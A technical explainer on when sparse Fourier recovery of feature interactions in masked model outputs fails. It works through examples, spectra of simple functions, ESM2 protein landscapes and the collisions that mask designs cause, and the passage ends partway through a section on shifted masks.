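# When sparse spectral recovery fails: dense spectra, high-order interactions and noise in masked model outputs

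## Masked queries, Fourier coefficients and the sparsity assumption

Sparse spectral recovery is a family of methods for explaining what drives a neural network's output. The analyst removes parts of the input or the network in many combinations, records one number from the model each time, and looks for a short formula that reproduces those numbers. Each term stands for an interaction, which is a group of words, image patches or internal components whose joint presence or absence changes the output. The methods use Fourier analysis on strings of zeros and ones, a standard tool of theoretical computer science, and search for the important terms with ideas from signal processing and coding theory. Since 2025 they have handled inputs of about a thousand features. They all assume that the formula is short, and when it isn't, they can still return a neat list of interactions.

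### Masks and value functions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, start with a sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Its six words are the features, so n = 6. A mask is a vector of n zeros and ones, with 1 for each feature kept and 0 for each feature removed. Removing a word usually means replacing it with a neutral placeholder. The mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) removes "never" and leaves "Her acting … fails to impress", which changes the review from positive to negative. The value function f(m) is the single number that the model outputs under mask m. Here it is the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) that a sentiment classifier gives to the label "positive". Six words allow 64 masks, so f has 64 values.

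A model that writes free text has no class score, so Kang and colleagues measure the probability of its original answer when parts of the prompt are missing.

Methods that score each word separately work poorly on the review. "Never" and "fails" each sound negative and are praise only as a pair, yet these methods give each word a positive score.

The same terms apply to components inside a model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, as features. Attention heads are parallel units within each layer that move information between words. The experiment covered three consecutive layers at a time, each with 32 heads, so n = 96. A removed head outputs zero, and the code scales up the remaining heads in its layer to compensate. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions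 about American history. Butler and colleagues drew 5,000 masks at random, at about 1.7 seconds per mask.

The function f depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the network. Changing the placeholder, not rescaling the surviving heads, or measuring log-probability instead of accuracy would each give a different f, so any interactions that a recovery finds are interactions in the particular f the analyst chose.

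### The transform, worked by hand

Every function f on masks of length n equals a sum of 2^n terms:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

Here k runs over all sets of features, each written as a zero-one vector like a mask, and m·k counts how many features of the set k stay under mask m. The factor (−1)^(m·k) is +1 when that count is even and −1 when it is odd. Each term therefore follows a parity (an XOR) of some features, and the Fourier coefficient F(k) is the weight of that parity. The inverse formula recovers the coefficients from the values:

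F(k) = (1/2^n) Σₘ (−1)^(m·k) f(m)

The 2^n coefficients make up the spectrum. The order of a coefficient, which much of the literature calls its "degree", is the number of features in its set.

A small case makes this concrete. Take three words of the review, "never", "fails" and "impress", and suppose that a classifier gives these scores (the numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic short):

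| Words that stay | m | f(m) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | 0 |
| impress | 001 | 2 |
| fails | 010 | −2 |
| fails, impress | 011 | −4 |
| never | 100 | −2 |
| never, impress | 101 | −4 |
| never, fails | 110 | 2 |
| all three | 111 | 4 |

To get F(k), add up f over the masks that keep an even number of the set's words, subtract the sum over the masks that keep an odd number, and divide by eight. For the pair "never, fails", the even masks keep both words or neither, and their scores add up to 0 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The odd masks keep exactly one of the two, and their scores add up to −2 − 4 − 2 − 4 = −12. So F = (8 + 12)/8 = 2.5. The other seven go the same way:

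| Set k | Order | Even sum | Odd sum | F(k) | F(k)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| never | 1 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| fails | 1 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| impress | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| never, fails | 2 | 8 | −12 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| never, impress | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | −6 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

We can check the coefficients on the full sentence, m = 111, where odd-order coefficients are subtracted and even-order ones are added. The sum is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 + 2.5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4, as it should be.

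Keeping "never" raises the average score from −1 to 0, but its coefficient is negative because the parity factor is −1 when the word stays. The average effect of keeping one feature, which game theorists call its Banzhaf value, is −2 times its order-1 coefficient. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 in the mask flips the sign of every odd-order coefficient but leaves all magnitudes unchanged. The two conventions are easy to confuse in Kang and colleagues, whose opening definitions use the same letter first for the words the mask removes and a few lines later for the words it keeps.

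The word "impress" has an order-1 coefficient of zero, although it changes the score by 2 points in every context. It raises the score when "never" and "fails" are both present or both absent and lowers it otherwise, so the four effects cancel. A search limited to single words and pairs would miss its influence, which appears only in the order-3 coefficient.

### Energy and Parseval's identity

Spectral energy is the sum of the squared coefficients. Without the constant term, it equals the variance of f over uniformly random masks, which is a form of Parseval's identity. Squaring the sum that defines f produces squared terms and cross terms. Each cross term contains the product of two different parities, which is itself a parity, equal to +1 on half the masks and −1 on the other half. The cross terms therefore average to zero over all masks, and only the squares F(k)² remain. As Bun (2022)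 notes in *Lecture Notes 2*, the constant coefficient is the mean of f, so subtracting its square from the average of f² leaves the variance.

In the example, the mean is −0.5, the average of f² is 64/8 = 8, and the variance is 8 − 0.25 = 7.75. The squared coefficients of orders 1 to 3 also add up to 0.5 + 6.25 + 1 = 7.75. Order 2 accounts for 81% of the variance, order 3 for 13%, and order 1 (single words) for 6%.

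We can also use those percentages to predict the accuracy of a surrogate. A surrogate is a simple function that approximates the model, built from the coefficients that a method recovers. If those coefficients are exact, the surrogate's R², the share of the variance of f that it explains, equals the share of energy that it includes. A surrogate with only the constant and the pair "never, fails" has an R² of 0.81, while the best formula that scores each word separately has an R² of 0.06.

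### Why recovery needs a sparse, low-order spectrum

With three features, eight queries determine all eight Fourier coefficients. With 100 features there are 2^100 coefficients, about 1.3 × 10^30, and nobody can query a model that many times. Kang and colleagues used 31,488 queries for inputs of 93 to 215 features in their main setting, and Butler and colleagues say SPEX needs roughly 20,000 for 100 features. Each query gives one linear equation in the coefficients. With tens of thousands of equations and 10^30 unknowns, infinitely many functions agree with every query, so choosing among them requires an assumption beyond the data.

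The two assumptions are that the spectrum is sparse and that it is low-order. A spectrum is sparse when a few coefficients hold nearly all the energy, and dense when the energy is spread over very many. It is low-order when the large coefficients involve few features each. Bun (2022), in *Lecture Notes 4*, defines the degree of a function as the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. That definition is too strict to be useful for a neural network, since a tiny coefficient on all 100 features would make the degree 100, so in practice the order is judged by which coefficients hold most of the energy.

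Sparsity and low order do not imply each other. The parity of all 100 features has a single non-zero coefficient, but its order is 100, while a weighted sum of 1,000 words has only order-1 terms and may need 1,000 coefficients. Low order alone leaves too many candidates, since 100 features have about 79 million sets of five or fewer members and there are only some 30,000 queries. Assuming sparsity as well makes recovery possible with that many queries. Low order reduces the information needed to identify each important set, which has to come from the masks. Identifying one of the 79 million sets takes about 26 bits, compared with 100 bits for an arbitrary subset of 100 features.

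The evidence that language models satisfy the assumptions is fair. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, Kang and colleagues found that surrogates with about 150 coefficients on average explained 93% of the variance over random masks. On passages of 512 to 1,023 words from DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, the surrogates averaged 36 coefficients and explained 55%. The smaller number of coefficients doesn't show that the DROP spectrum is sparser, because the algorithm builds short surrogates and these left 45% of the variance unexplained.

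*Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a newer example from outside language. SPEX surrogates with relatively few coefficients reached a high R² on value functions from a protein model, with most of the variance at low orders. The search had a maximum order of 5, but because R² was high, only the small share of variance that the surrogates left unexplained could come from higher orders.

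Other work supports sparsity in the Möbius basis, where each coefficient is the weight of an AND interaction that is active only when every feature in its set is kept. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the top 3% to 5% of these interactions nearly reproduce a language model's output on all 2^n masked inputs. Checking every mask is possible only for small n, and for large n a fixed percentage is a huge number of interactions, since 3% of 2^100 is about 4 × 10^28. Sparsity in one basis also does not guarantee sparsity in the other. A single AND of five features has 32 non-zero Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude. The invented review has seven non-zero Möbius coefficients and five non-zero Fourier coefficients.

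*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also restates a theorem for AND interactions, which gives three conditions that together suffice for sparsity. The network must encode no interactions of extremely high order, its average confidence must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence must not collapse on partly masked inputs. The proof therefore assumes low order. The review violates the condition on rising confidence, since its average score is 0, −0.67, −2 and 4 with zero, one, two and three words visible. These conditions may not be necessary, and the review's spectrum is still concentrated, but a simple double negative is enough to put an input outside the theorem.

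### How recovery fails, with and without a warning

The tools SPEX and ProxySPEX both rely on these assumptions. SPEX chooses its masks in advance so that a decoding algorithm can pick out the large coefficients. ProxySPEX queries random masks, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs and computes the coefficients from the trees, using about a tenth as many queries. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) announced in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that both are now in the open-source SHAP-IQ package. Kang and colleagues state the main limitation: "without an underlying sparse structure, SPEX can fail". Butler and colleagues add that when the trees fit the model badly, the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning.

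Recovery can fail in several ways. A missing interaction is a real coefficient that the method does not report, such as the order-3 term in the review if a tool returned only the pair. A spurious coefficient is one that the method reports but the model does not have. Poor reconstruction means that the surrogate predicts the model's outputs badly on masks not used for fitting. By Parseval's identity, the shortfall in R² over all masks equals the sum of the squared coefficient errors divided by the energy. In the review, leaving out the order-3 coefficient lowers R² by 1/7.75, or about 0.13, and so does inventing a coefficient of size 1 on "never, impress". A low R² alone is therefore not enough to identify the error. R² can be low even when every reported coefficient is correct, if the rest of the energy is spread over a million small terms.

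The method can fail silently, returning a plausible list of interactions with no warning that the list is wrong or badly incomplete. An analyst has to check for these failures, and the software makes them easy to miss. The example in the documentation for *SPEX* in the shapiq package runs the method on a known function of eight features, with a weight of 0.4 on the first, 0.3 on the second and a bonus of 0.5 when both are kept. The printout gives the type of interaction value, the number of queries used and ten values, but no reconstruction score.

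The printed values for the first two features, 0.15 and 0.05, are also wrong, although the bonus is correct at 0.5. Shapley-type interaction values of this kind should add up to the function's output with every feature present, which is 0.95, but these add up to 0.45. Each of the two wrong values is too low by 0.25, half the bonus, which suggests that the recovery itself went well and the mistake was made in converting the recovered coefficients into Shapley interactions. Someone who did not already know the function would have no reason to doubt the list.

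According to its source code, shapiq by default lets SPEX search for interactions up to a soft limit of order 5 but reports only Shapley interactions up to order 2. The order-3 term of the review would therefore never appear as a separate term, even after a perfect recovery, unless the user asked for higher orders.

The ProxySPEX code in shapiq keeps the largest Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees until they hold 95% of the energy. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes this cutoff as 95% of "the total squared Fourier mass", which here means the total for the trees. If the trees explained only 30% of the model's variance, the code would still keep 95% of the trees' energy and return a list in the same format.

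## Which model outputs have dense or high-order spectra

### Spectra of simple functions

Sparsity and low order can fail separately, as four simple functions show. Their spectra take only a few lines of arithmetic.

A parity of d features, with outputs of ±1, is one term of the Fourier sum, so it has a single nonzero coefficient, of size 1 and order d. With d = 30, a search that stops at order 5 finds nothing, because every set of five or fewer features has an average effect of zero.

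An AND of d features outputs 1 when all of them are kept and 0 otherwise. It is the product of d mask bits, where each bit m is 1 if its feature is kept and 0 if it is masked. Each bit can be written as (1 − (−1)^m)/2, and multiplying these expressions gives one term for each subset of the d features, with a coefficient of plus or minus 2^−d. An AND therefore has 2^d coefficients of equal magnitude, and most of the energy lies near order d/2 because most subsets have about d/2 members. For five features, orders 1 to 5 hold 16%, 32%, 32%, 16% and 3% of the variance.

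Large ANDs are dense but hard to notice. An AND of 20 features has about a million coefficients. It outputs 1 on only about one mask in a million, so its variance is about one millionth, and an analyst who draws 30,000 random masks will almost certainly see only zeros. A model that answers a question only when 20 facts are all present would therefore look like one that never answers.

A majority vote of five features outputs +1 when at least three are kept and −1 otherwise. A single feature decides the vote only when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of their 16 combinations, so each of the five order-1 coefficients has size 6/16 = 0.375. Swapping the kept and removed features reverses the vote, so all even-order coefficients are zero. The ten order-3 coefficients have size 0.125, and the single order-5 coefficient has size 0.375. The squares of these 16 coefficients add up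 to 1, with 0.70 at order 1, 0.16 at order 3 and 0.14 at order 5. A surrogate with only single-feature terms would reach an R² of 0.70, and adding all pairwise terms would not improve it.

A random function has an independent random output for every mask. Each coefficient averages the same 2^n outputs with a different pattern of signs, so all coefficients have the same expected square and the energy spreads evenly over the whole spectrum. Most sets have about n/2 members, so they hold most of the energy. With 100 features, sets of five or fewer features hold about 6 × 10^−23 of the energy.

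| Function | Non-zero coefficients | Where the energy lies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of n separate effects | n | order 1 |
| Parity of d features | 1 | order d |
| AND of d features | 2^d | around order d/2 |
| Majority of five | 16 | 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14 at orders 1, 3 and 5 |
| Random function of n features | 2^n | around order n/2 |

In the Möbius basis, AND is sparse and parity is dense, the reverse of the Fourier basis. An AND has one nonzero Möbius coefficient, while a parity of d features has 2^d of them, with sizes up to 2^d. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists parity among the cases where AND interactions (Möbius coefficients) are not sparse, along with periodic outputs, random noise and ORs over many features.

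### How the output scale changes the spectrum

The same network can have a sparse or a dense spectrum depending on which output the analyst uses. Suppose a logit is −5 when five words are all masked and rises by 2 for each word kept. As a function of the mask, the logit has no terms above order 1. The probability is a curved function of the logit that flattens near 0 and 1, and this curvature creates interactions between the words. A pass/fail score that records only whether the probability is above 0.5 is exactly the majority vote of the five words.

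| Number read from the model | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability, each word worth 2 logits | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability, each word worth 4 logits | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Pass or fail | 70% | 16% | 14% |

Perfect recovery on the pass/fail score would give an order-5 interaction, which would be correct for that value function. But that interaction would not show that the network combines the five words in some special way.

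Exponentials have a stronger effect than probabilities. For generated answers, Butler and colleagues used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Effects that add up in the log-probability therefore multiply in the perplexity. Suppose ten sentences act independently and removing any one of them doubles the perplexity. The logarithm of the perplexity then has only order-1 terms, while the perplexity has 1,024 non-zero coefficients, with 59% of the variance at order 1, 30% at order 2, 9% at order 3 and the rest above. Taking the logarithm removes these interactions because the effects multiply, but it would create interactions if the effects added up in the perplexity itself.

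Accuracy over a set of questions is an average of pass/fail results. Because the Fourier transform is linear, the spectrum of this average is the average of the questions' spectra. High-order terms that differ across questions shrink in the average, while terms that the questions share remain. Accuracy over 120 questions should therefore have a smoother spectrum than the result on a single question, though interactions that matter for only a few questions may be hard to see in it.

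In an experiment on real model outputs, *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* searched for the best set of positions to change in a protein. It replaced the value function with an exponential that exaggerates the highest values, controlled by a parameter β. For β between 0.25 and 8, the spectrum stayed about as sparse. At larger values, more energy moved to high orders, the spectrum grew denser, and a high R² became difficult to reach. In the limit of large β, the function is 1 on the best mask and 0 on all others. This is an AND over all n features, with some required to be absent, and it has 2^n coefficients of equal size.

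### The ESM2 landscapes

A complete transform over ten features takes only 1,024 queries and requires no sparsity assumption. In *On Recovering Higher-Order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024) computed complete transforms for ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences to predict hidden amino acids. Their features were sites in a protein. At each site, a mask either kept the original amino acid or replaced it with another one chosen at random beforehand. The value function was a score derived from ESM2's output for the resulting sequence.

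Tsui and Aghazadeh studied green fluorescent protein (GFP), the tumour protein TP53, and GB1, a small protein domain. In each protein they chose two regions with a regular folded structure, two in unstructured coils and one from earlier laboratory experiments. Each region had 10 sites, except the experimental one in GFP, which had 13. They repeated the analysis of each region 19 times with different replacement amino acids. This should give 5 × 3 × 19 = 285 landscapes, but they report 228, which would match four regions per protein.

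They summarised each spectrum with two numbers. "Sparsity" is the fraction of coefficients up to order 5 whose size exceeds a threshold, so despite its name a high value means a dense spectrum. Ten sites have 638 coefficients up to order 5, so a sparsity of 0.1 means about 64 exceed the threshold and 0.5 means about 320. "Ruggedness" is the energy-weighted average order of the coefficients up to order 5, which is 1 for a purely additive landscape. They also repeated the analysis with a second published formula for scoring a sequence with ESM2.

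| Protein | Sparsity, main score | Ruggedness, main score | Sparsity, second score | Ruggedness, second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| GFP | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1.8 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.1 |
| GB1 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1.8 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |

TP53 is nearly additive, while GFP and GB1 have many coefficients above the threshold and clear interactions. Landscapes from the same protein differed almost as much as landscapes from different proteins. GB1 landscapes ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in sparsity and from 1.1 to 2.5 in ruggedness. Changing only the replacement amino acids at the same sites moved sparsity an average of 65% and ruggedness an average of 30% from their means. Whether the sites lay in a folded structure or a coil made no visible difference. An analyst therefore can't assume from one input's spectrum that the next will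 be similar.

Tsui and Aghazadeh say that pairwise and third-order interactions dominate in GFP and GB1. An average order of 1.8 does not establish this, because it could come, for example, from 45% of the energy at order 1, 35% at order 2, 15% at order 3 and 5% at order 4. A random function of ten features, also cut off at order 5, would have a ruggedness of 4.0, so even the most rugged GB1 landscape was far from random. GFP and GB1 look dense but fairly low-order.

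The sparsity measure also compares coefficients with a threshold in squared units, the variance of the coefficients divided by a constant. Multiplying every score by ten would therefore change the sparsity value without changing the shape of the spectrum, so part of the gap between the two scoring formulas could come from their scales. Ruggedness, as an average order, does not depend on scale, and it also fell with the second formula, so the choice of output changed the interactions and not only their scale.

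Tsui and Aghazadeh divide the landscapes into three regions by sparsity value. Below 0.25, a linear model can recover the interactions. They consider sparse Fourier methods applicable but increasingly difficult in the other two regions, from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. Their view that these methods apply in the top region is hard to reconcile with their remark that landscapes both dense and rugged violate the sparsity assumption, since the region includes landscapes where nearly every coefficient passes the threshold.

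They then tried sparse recovery on the full problem, in which each of ten GB1 sites can hold any of the 20 amino acids. Scoring all 20^10 (about 10^13) sequences would have taken 3,247 years on their server. Their algorithm, q-SFT, is a sparse Fourier transform for alphabets with more than two letters. With 7.04 million queries, it produced surrogates whose R² on 10,000 random sequences was 0.66 for the experimental sites and 0.72 for the coil sites.

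Order 1 coefficients held 92.2% of the recovered variance at the experimental sites and 99.2% at the coil sites, and order 2 coefficients held the rest. q-SFT recovered nothing of order 3 or above, although those orders held 10% of the variance at the experimental sites and 3% at the coil sites in the complete binary transforms. Someone with only the recovered coefficients would have concluded that the coil sites are nearly independent in ESM2. Tsui and Aghazadeh describe this in their abstract as recovery of "all interactions", but they acknowledge in their discussion that q-SFT misses higher-order coefficients when noise is high and the spectrum is less sparse.

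The number of coefficients helps to explain the omission. With 20 letters per site, ten sites have 190 coefficients of order 1, 16,245 of order 2 and 823,080 of order 3. Even if the third-order terms together accounted for 10% of the variance, each would account for about a ten-millionth of the total on average, so none would stand out unless a few were much larger than the rest.

Subtracting the 10% from the 34% of variance that the surrogate left unexplained doesn't give the low-order share of the missing variance, because the two percentages describe different functions. When a site can hold only two of its 20 amino acids, part of the energy of a third-order interaction appears at orders 1 and 2, because the interaction's average over those two amino acids is usually not zero. The binary transforms therefore probably understate the high-order share in the full space, and the study doesn't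 show how much of the missing variance came from many small low-order terms and how much from high orders.

The study also covers only one model, with 10 to 13 sites at a time, while users of sparse recovery often have hundreds of features. At ten sites, the cut at order 5 leaves out 386 of the 1,024 coefficients, and any energy in them would raise the true average order. Tsui and Aghazadeh justify the cut by arguing that interactions become less likely to be biologically meaningful as their order increases. That is reasonable for studying biology, but a sparse recovery has to approximate the model's output whether or not the interactions make biological sense.

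### Evidence that transformers favour low orders

ESM2 is a transformer, like most current language models, and several theoretical results suggest that transformers learn low-order functions more easily. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, base their argument on average sensitivity. For a function with outputs of ±1, this is the number of inputs that would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over all input settings. It also equals the sum of each squared coefficient times its order. In a majority vote of five, each vote is decisive with probability 0.375, so the average sensitivity is 5 × 0.375 = 1.875, which matches the sum from the spectrum, 0.703 × 1 + 0.156 × 3 + 0.141 × 5. The average sensitivity of parity on n inputs is n, the maximum possible, while that of majority grows only like the square root of n.

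Hahn and Rofin's main theorem covers transformers that compute functions whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. On long enough inputs, an arbitrarily small random change to such a transformer's weights changes its outputs substantially. Gradient-based training tends to settle where small weight changes have little effect, so they argue that it rarely finds such functions. They trained small transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sensitivity to weight changes rose steadily with length only for parity, which fits their argument.

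They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random functions of ten bits, then used the trained models to label all 1,024. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the random originals, especially with fewer training examples. This preference for low sensitivity is not a hard limit, since transformers trained on all 1,024 examples could fit the random functions, which have completely dense spectra, and 39 training runs succeeded on the parity of 25 bits.

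*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) describes a related bias towards low-order terms, using a majority vote of three as an example. With yes as 1 and no as −1, the majority equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has an order-3 term. If voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data, then x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 on every example. Substituting this gives ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃), which fits the training data perfectly and has no terms above order 2. A network biased towards low orders learns this formula, so it wrongly returns yes when voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes.

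The preference for low orders might keep a model's response to masked prompts simple, because text with half its words missing is unlike most training text and the response is largely extrapolation. The evidence for transformers is thin, though. According to Hahn and Rofin, Abbe and colleagues proved their result for simpler models and tested transformers on only three functions. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) reports that the preference weakens for non-binary inputs and that it is still an open question what else drives generalisation in transformers.

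*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test error with a term proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients times the cube of the order. With the same number of coefficients, going from order 2 to order 5 multiplies this term by about 16. The result assumes an idealised learner that finds a solution at least as insensitive to weight changes as a transformer constructed by hand in the paper. For ten pairwise parities on 20 bits, the version of the bound that relies partly on measurement becomes informative with 8,192 training examples, while the fully mathematical version needs about two billion.

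Butler and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues for the claim that transformers have sparse spectra, and Hahn and Rofin and a paper by Abbe for the claim that they are low-degree. Ren and colleagues' result is the theorem on AND interactions described earlier, which assumes low order and does not depend on the architecture. Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies in the limit of long inputs, to transformers that read the whole input at once (most chat models read left to right), and describes the solutions available to training rather than the training process. All of this work also studies which functions a network can easily learn, whereas a value function is a trained network's response to masked inputs. The two are similar, since each position of a masked prompt takes one of two values, but none of these theorems covers the response to masking.

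Step-by-step reasoning weakens the case further. Hahn and Rofin show that a transformer that writes out intermediate results needs only low sensitivity at each step, and theirs computed parity this way on inputs of around 300 bits without the sharp rise in sensitivity to weight changes. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph as other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length. A model that solves such tasks in steps computes a function of high average order. The spectrum measured by masking may be different again. For example, if the features are the digits of a multiplication problem and the value function is the probability of the original product, removing any digit will probably make the answer wrong, so the value function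 is close to an AND of all the digits.

*ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much information about first- to fourth-order interactions in GB1 experiments survives through ESM2's layers. In the first run, the last layer kept 96% of the peak value for order 1 and 81% for order 4. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave 93% and 96%. The researchers concluded that they had no robust evidence that the model selectively loses high-order information, or that it keeps all orders equally well.

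### Protein diffusion models and language models

Measurements on models in use give more direct evidence than these theorems, and the most recent ones again come from proteins. In *Spectral Feedback*, the features are positions in a protein sequence, and a mask selects which ones a generative model fills in again. The value function is the average predicted stability of 64 resulting sequences. For the two proteins examined closely, the SPEX surrogates had an R² of at least 0.7 with 100,000 queries, and terms of order 3 or lower accounted for most of the variance. 2KVV was mainly first-order, while R6-560 had substantial higher-order terms.

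An R² of 0.7 leaves up to 30% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from random variation between the generated sequences, many small coefficients, or interactions above the search's order limit. Replacing the average of the 64 sequences with their maximum gave a lower R² under the same budget. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the maximum's greater variance.

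The researchers also compared ProxySPEX with LASSO regression on single positions as a guide for improving proteins. In a single trial on each protein, the final reward with ProxySPEX was 8.3% higher for 2KVV and 24% higher for R6-560, which is consistent with the difference between the two proteins' spectra. Across the whole test set the two methods performed almost equally, and LASSO was slightly ahead for one of the three generators. Most of these proteins had mainly first-order value functions, so the high R² values are weak evidence that SPEX can recover a spectrum with strong interactions.

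For language models, Ren and colleagues came closest to a complete measurement. They took 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, chose ten words in each and computed all 1,024 AND interactions for three models. On average, 29 interactions passed their threshold in OPT-1.3B, 30 in Aquila-7B and 51 in LLaMA-7B, and high-order interactions were usually close to zero. Between 10% and 15% of the sentences violated the theorem's condition on rising confidence, and these had more interactions, averaging 43 to 80. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, almost twice the mean of 29, so some sentences must have had far more interactions than average.

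Ren and colleagues counted only interactions larger than 5% of the largest one, so their count doesn't measure energy. Nine hundred interactions at 4% of the largest would all be left out, although their squares would add up to 1.4 times the square of the largest. The output they measured was the log odds of the correct answer, and the section on output scale above gives reason to expect a less sparse result for a raw probability. The models they tested date from 2022 and 2023 and are small by current standards.

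For longer inputs, the evidence comes from the recovery tools. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of their full tree surrogates on film reviews and image captions, but that count doesn't cover the part of the output that the trees failed to fit. Their evidence on how interactions nest inside one another comes only from inputs where SPEX reached an R² above 0.9, and SPEX's R² falls as inputs get longer. This selection is most likely to exclude inputs with dense spectra.

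None of these studies reports a complete Fourier spectrum for a large language model, even on a short input, although Ren and colleagues' 1,024 outputs per sentence would be enough to compute one. The studies also don't measure how much of a language model's energy lies above order 5, compare the spectra of a logit, a probability and a pass/fail score on the same prompts, or examine tasks such as multi-step arithmetic, where many parts of the prompt are necessary at once. Some of these measurements are feasible. A complete transform of 16 features takes 65,536 queries, about twice as many as Kang and colleagues used on a single input in their main setting.

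## Choosing the masks and the collisions they cause

With dozens or hundreds of features, an analyst can query the model on only a tiny share of the possible masks, and the masks chosen determine which Fourier coefficients get mixed together. SPEX and the older algorithms it builds on select masks so that this mixing, called aliasing, follows an exact rule.

### From masks to bins

Subsampling has four steps:

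1. Pick a small number b and a matrix M of zeros and ones, with b rows and one column per feature. SPEX uses b = 8 and fills M with coin flips.
2. For each of the 2^b vectors ℓ of length b, compute the mask Mᵀℓ. The vector ℓ selects some rows of M, and the mask is the XOR of those rows.
3. Query the model on these 2^b masks and call the results u(ℓ).
4. Apply the Fourier transform to u, which is a function of only b bits. This gives 2^b outputs U(j).

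Each output is a bin, and it contains a sum of the model's coefficients:

U(j) = sum of F(k) over all k with Mk = j

The product Mk is also computed with XOR, so each entry is 1 if the corresponding row of M contains an odd number of the features in k, and 0 otherwise. Under the mask Mᵀℓ, the coefficient F(k) enters the output with the sign (−1)^((Mᵀℓ)·k), and (Mᵀℓ)·k has the same parity as ℓ·(Mk). Two sets with the same Mk therefore have the same sign on every mask in the subsample, so their coefficients always enter the outputs as a sum and can't be separated from those outputs alone.

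### A three-feature example

Take the invented review scores for "never", "fails" and "impress", and let M have the rows 101 and 011. The four vectors ℓ give the masks 000, 101, 011 and 110, on which the classifier's scores are 0, −4, −4 and 2. For bin 11, the transform subtracts the two middle scores and adds the others, so U(11) = (0 + 4 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2.5. The formula says which coefficients each bin contains:

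| Bin j | Sets with Mk = j | Sum of their coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | {} and {never, fails, impress} | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |
| 10 | {never} and {fails, impress} | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |
| 01 | {fails} and {never, impress} | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |
| 11 | {impress} and {never, fails} | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |

Bin 11 contains the interaction between "never" and "fails", but an effect of "impress" alone would fit it equally well. These four masks keep "impress" exactly when they keep just one of the other two words, so the parity of "never" and "fails" is the same as the presence of "impress". An analyst who prefers the simpler explanation would give "impress" a coefficient of 2.5, when its true coefficient is zero.

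The resulting surrogate has only a constant and three single-word terms, and it matches all four queries exactly. It predicts −3 for the full sentence, but the actual score is 4. Its R² over all eight masks is −0.87, so it does worse than always predicting the average score.

Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1940s. In a fractional factorial experiment, a researcher tests only some combinations of several treatments, and two effects are confounded if those combinations can't separate them. The four masks above are a standard design for three treatments, in which each treatment's own effect is confounded with the interaction of the other two.

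Masks can be judged the way statisticians judge designs, by the size of the smallest non-empty set that M maps to zero. Two coefficients share a bin exactly when M maps the XOR of their sets to zero, so a smaller set means more serious confounding. In the example that set has three features, which is why single words collide with pairs. If it had five, every single feature and every pair would have its own bin. But 256 bins can't achieve this for more than 22 features, because 23 features already have 277 coefficients of order 2 or below. With 100 features there are 5,051 of them, or about 20 per bin.

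A researcher with a few treatments can choose a design in which the effects that probably matter do not collide. With hundreds of words there is no good basis for that choice, so a random M is reasonable. However, two features with identical columns in M are always kept or masked together, and among 100 features with b = 8, about 19 pairs have identical columns. SPEX therefore draws three matrices independently and repeats the procedure with each. The chance that a given pair has identical columns in all three is about one in 17 million.

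### Shifted masks

A shift separates coefficients that share a bin. The analyst picks a vector p that marks a set of features and flips those features in every mask, removing the ones that were kept and keeping the ones that were removed. The same coefficients still share each bin, but each F(k) is now multiplied by (−1)^(p·k), which changes its sign if k contains an odd number of the flipped features.

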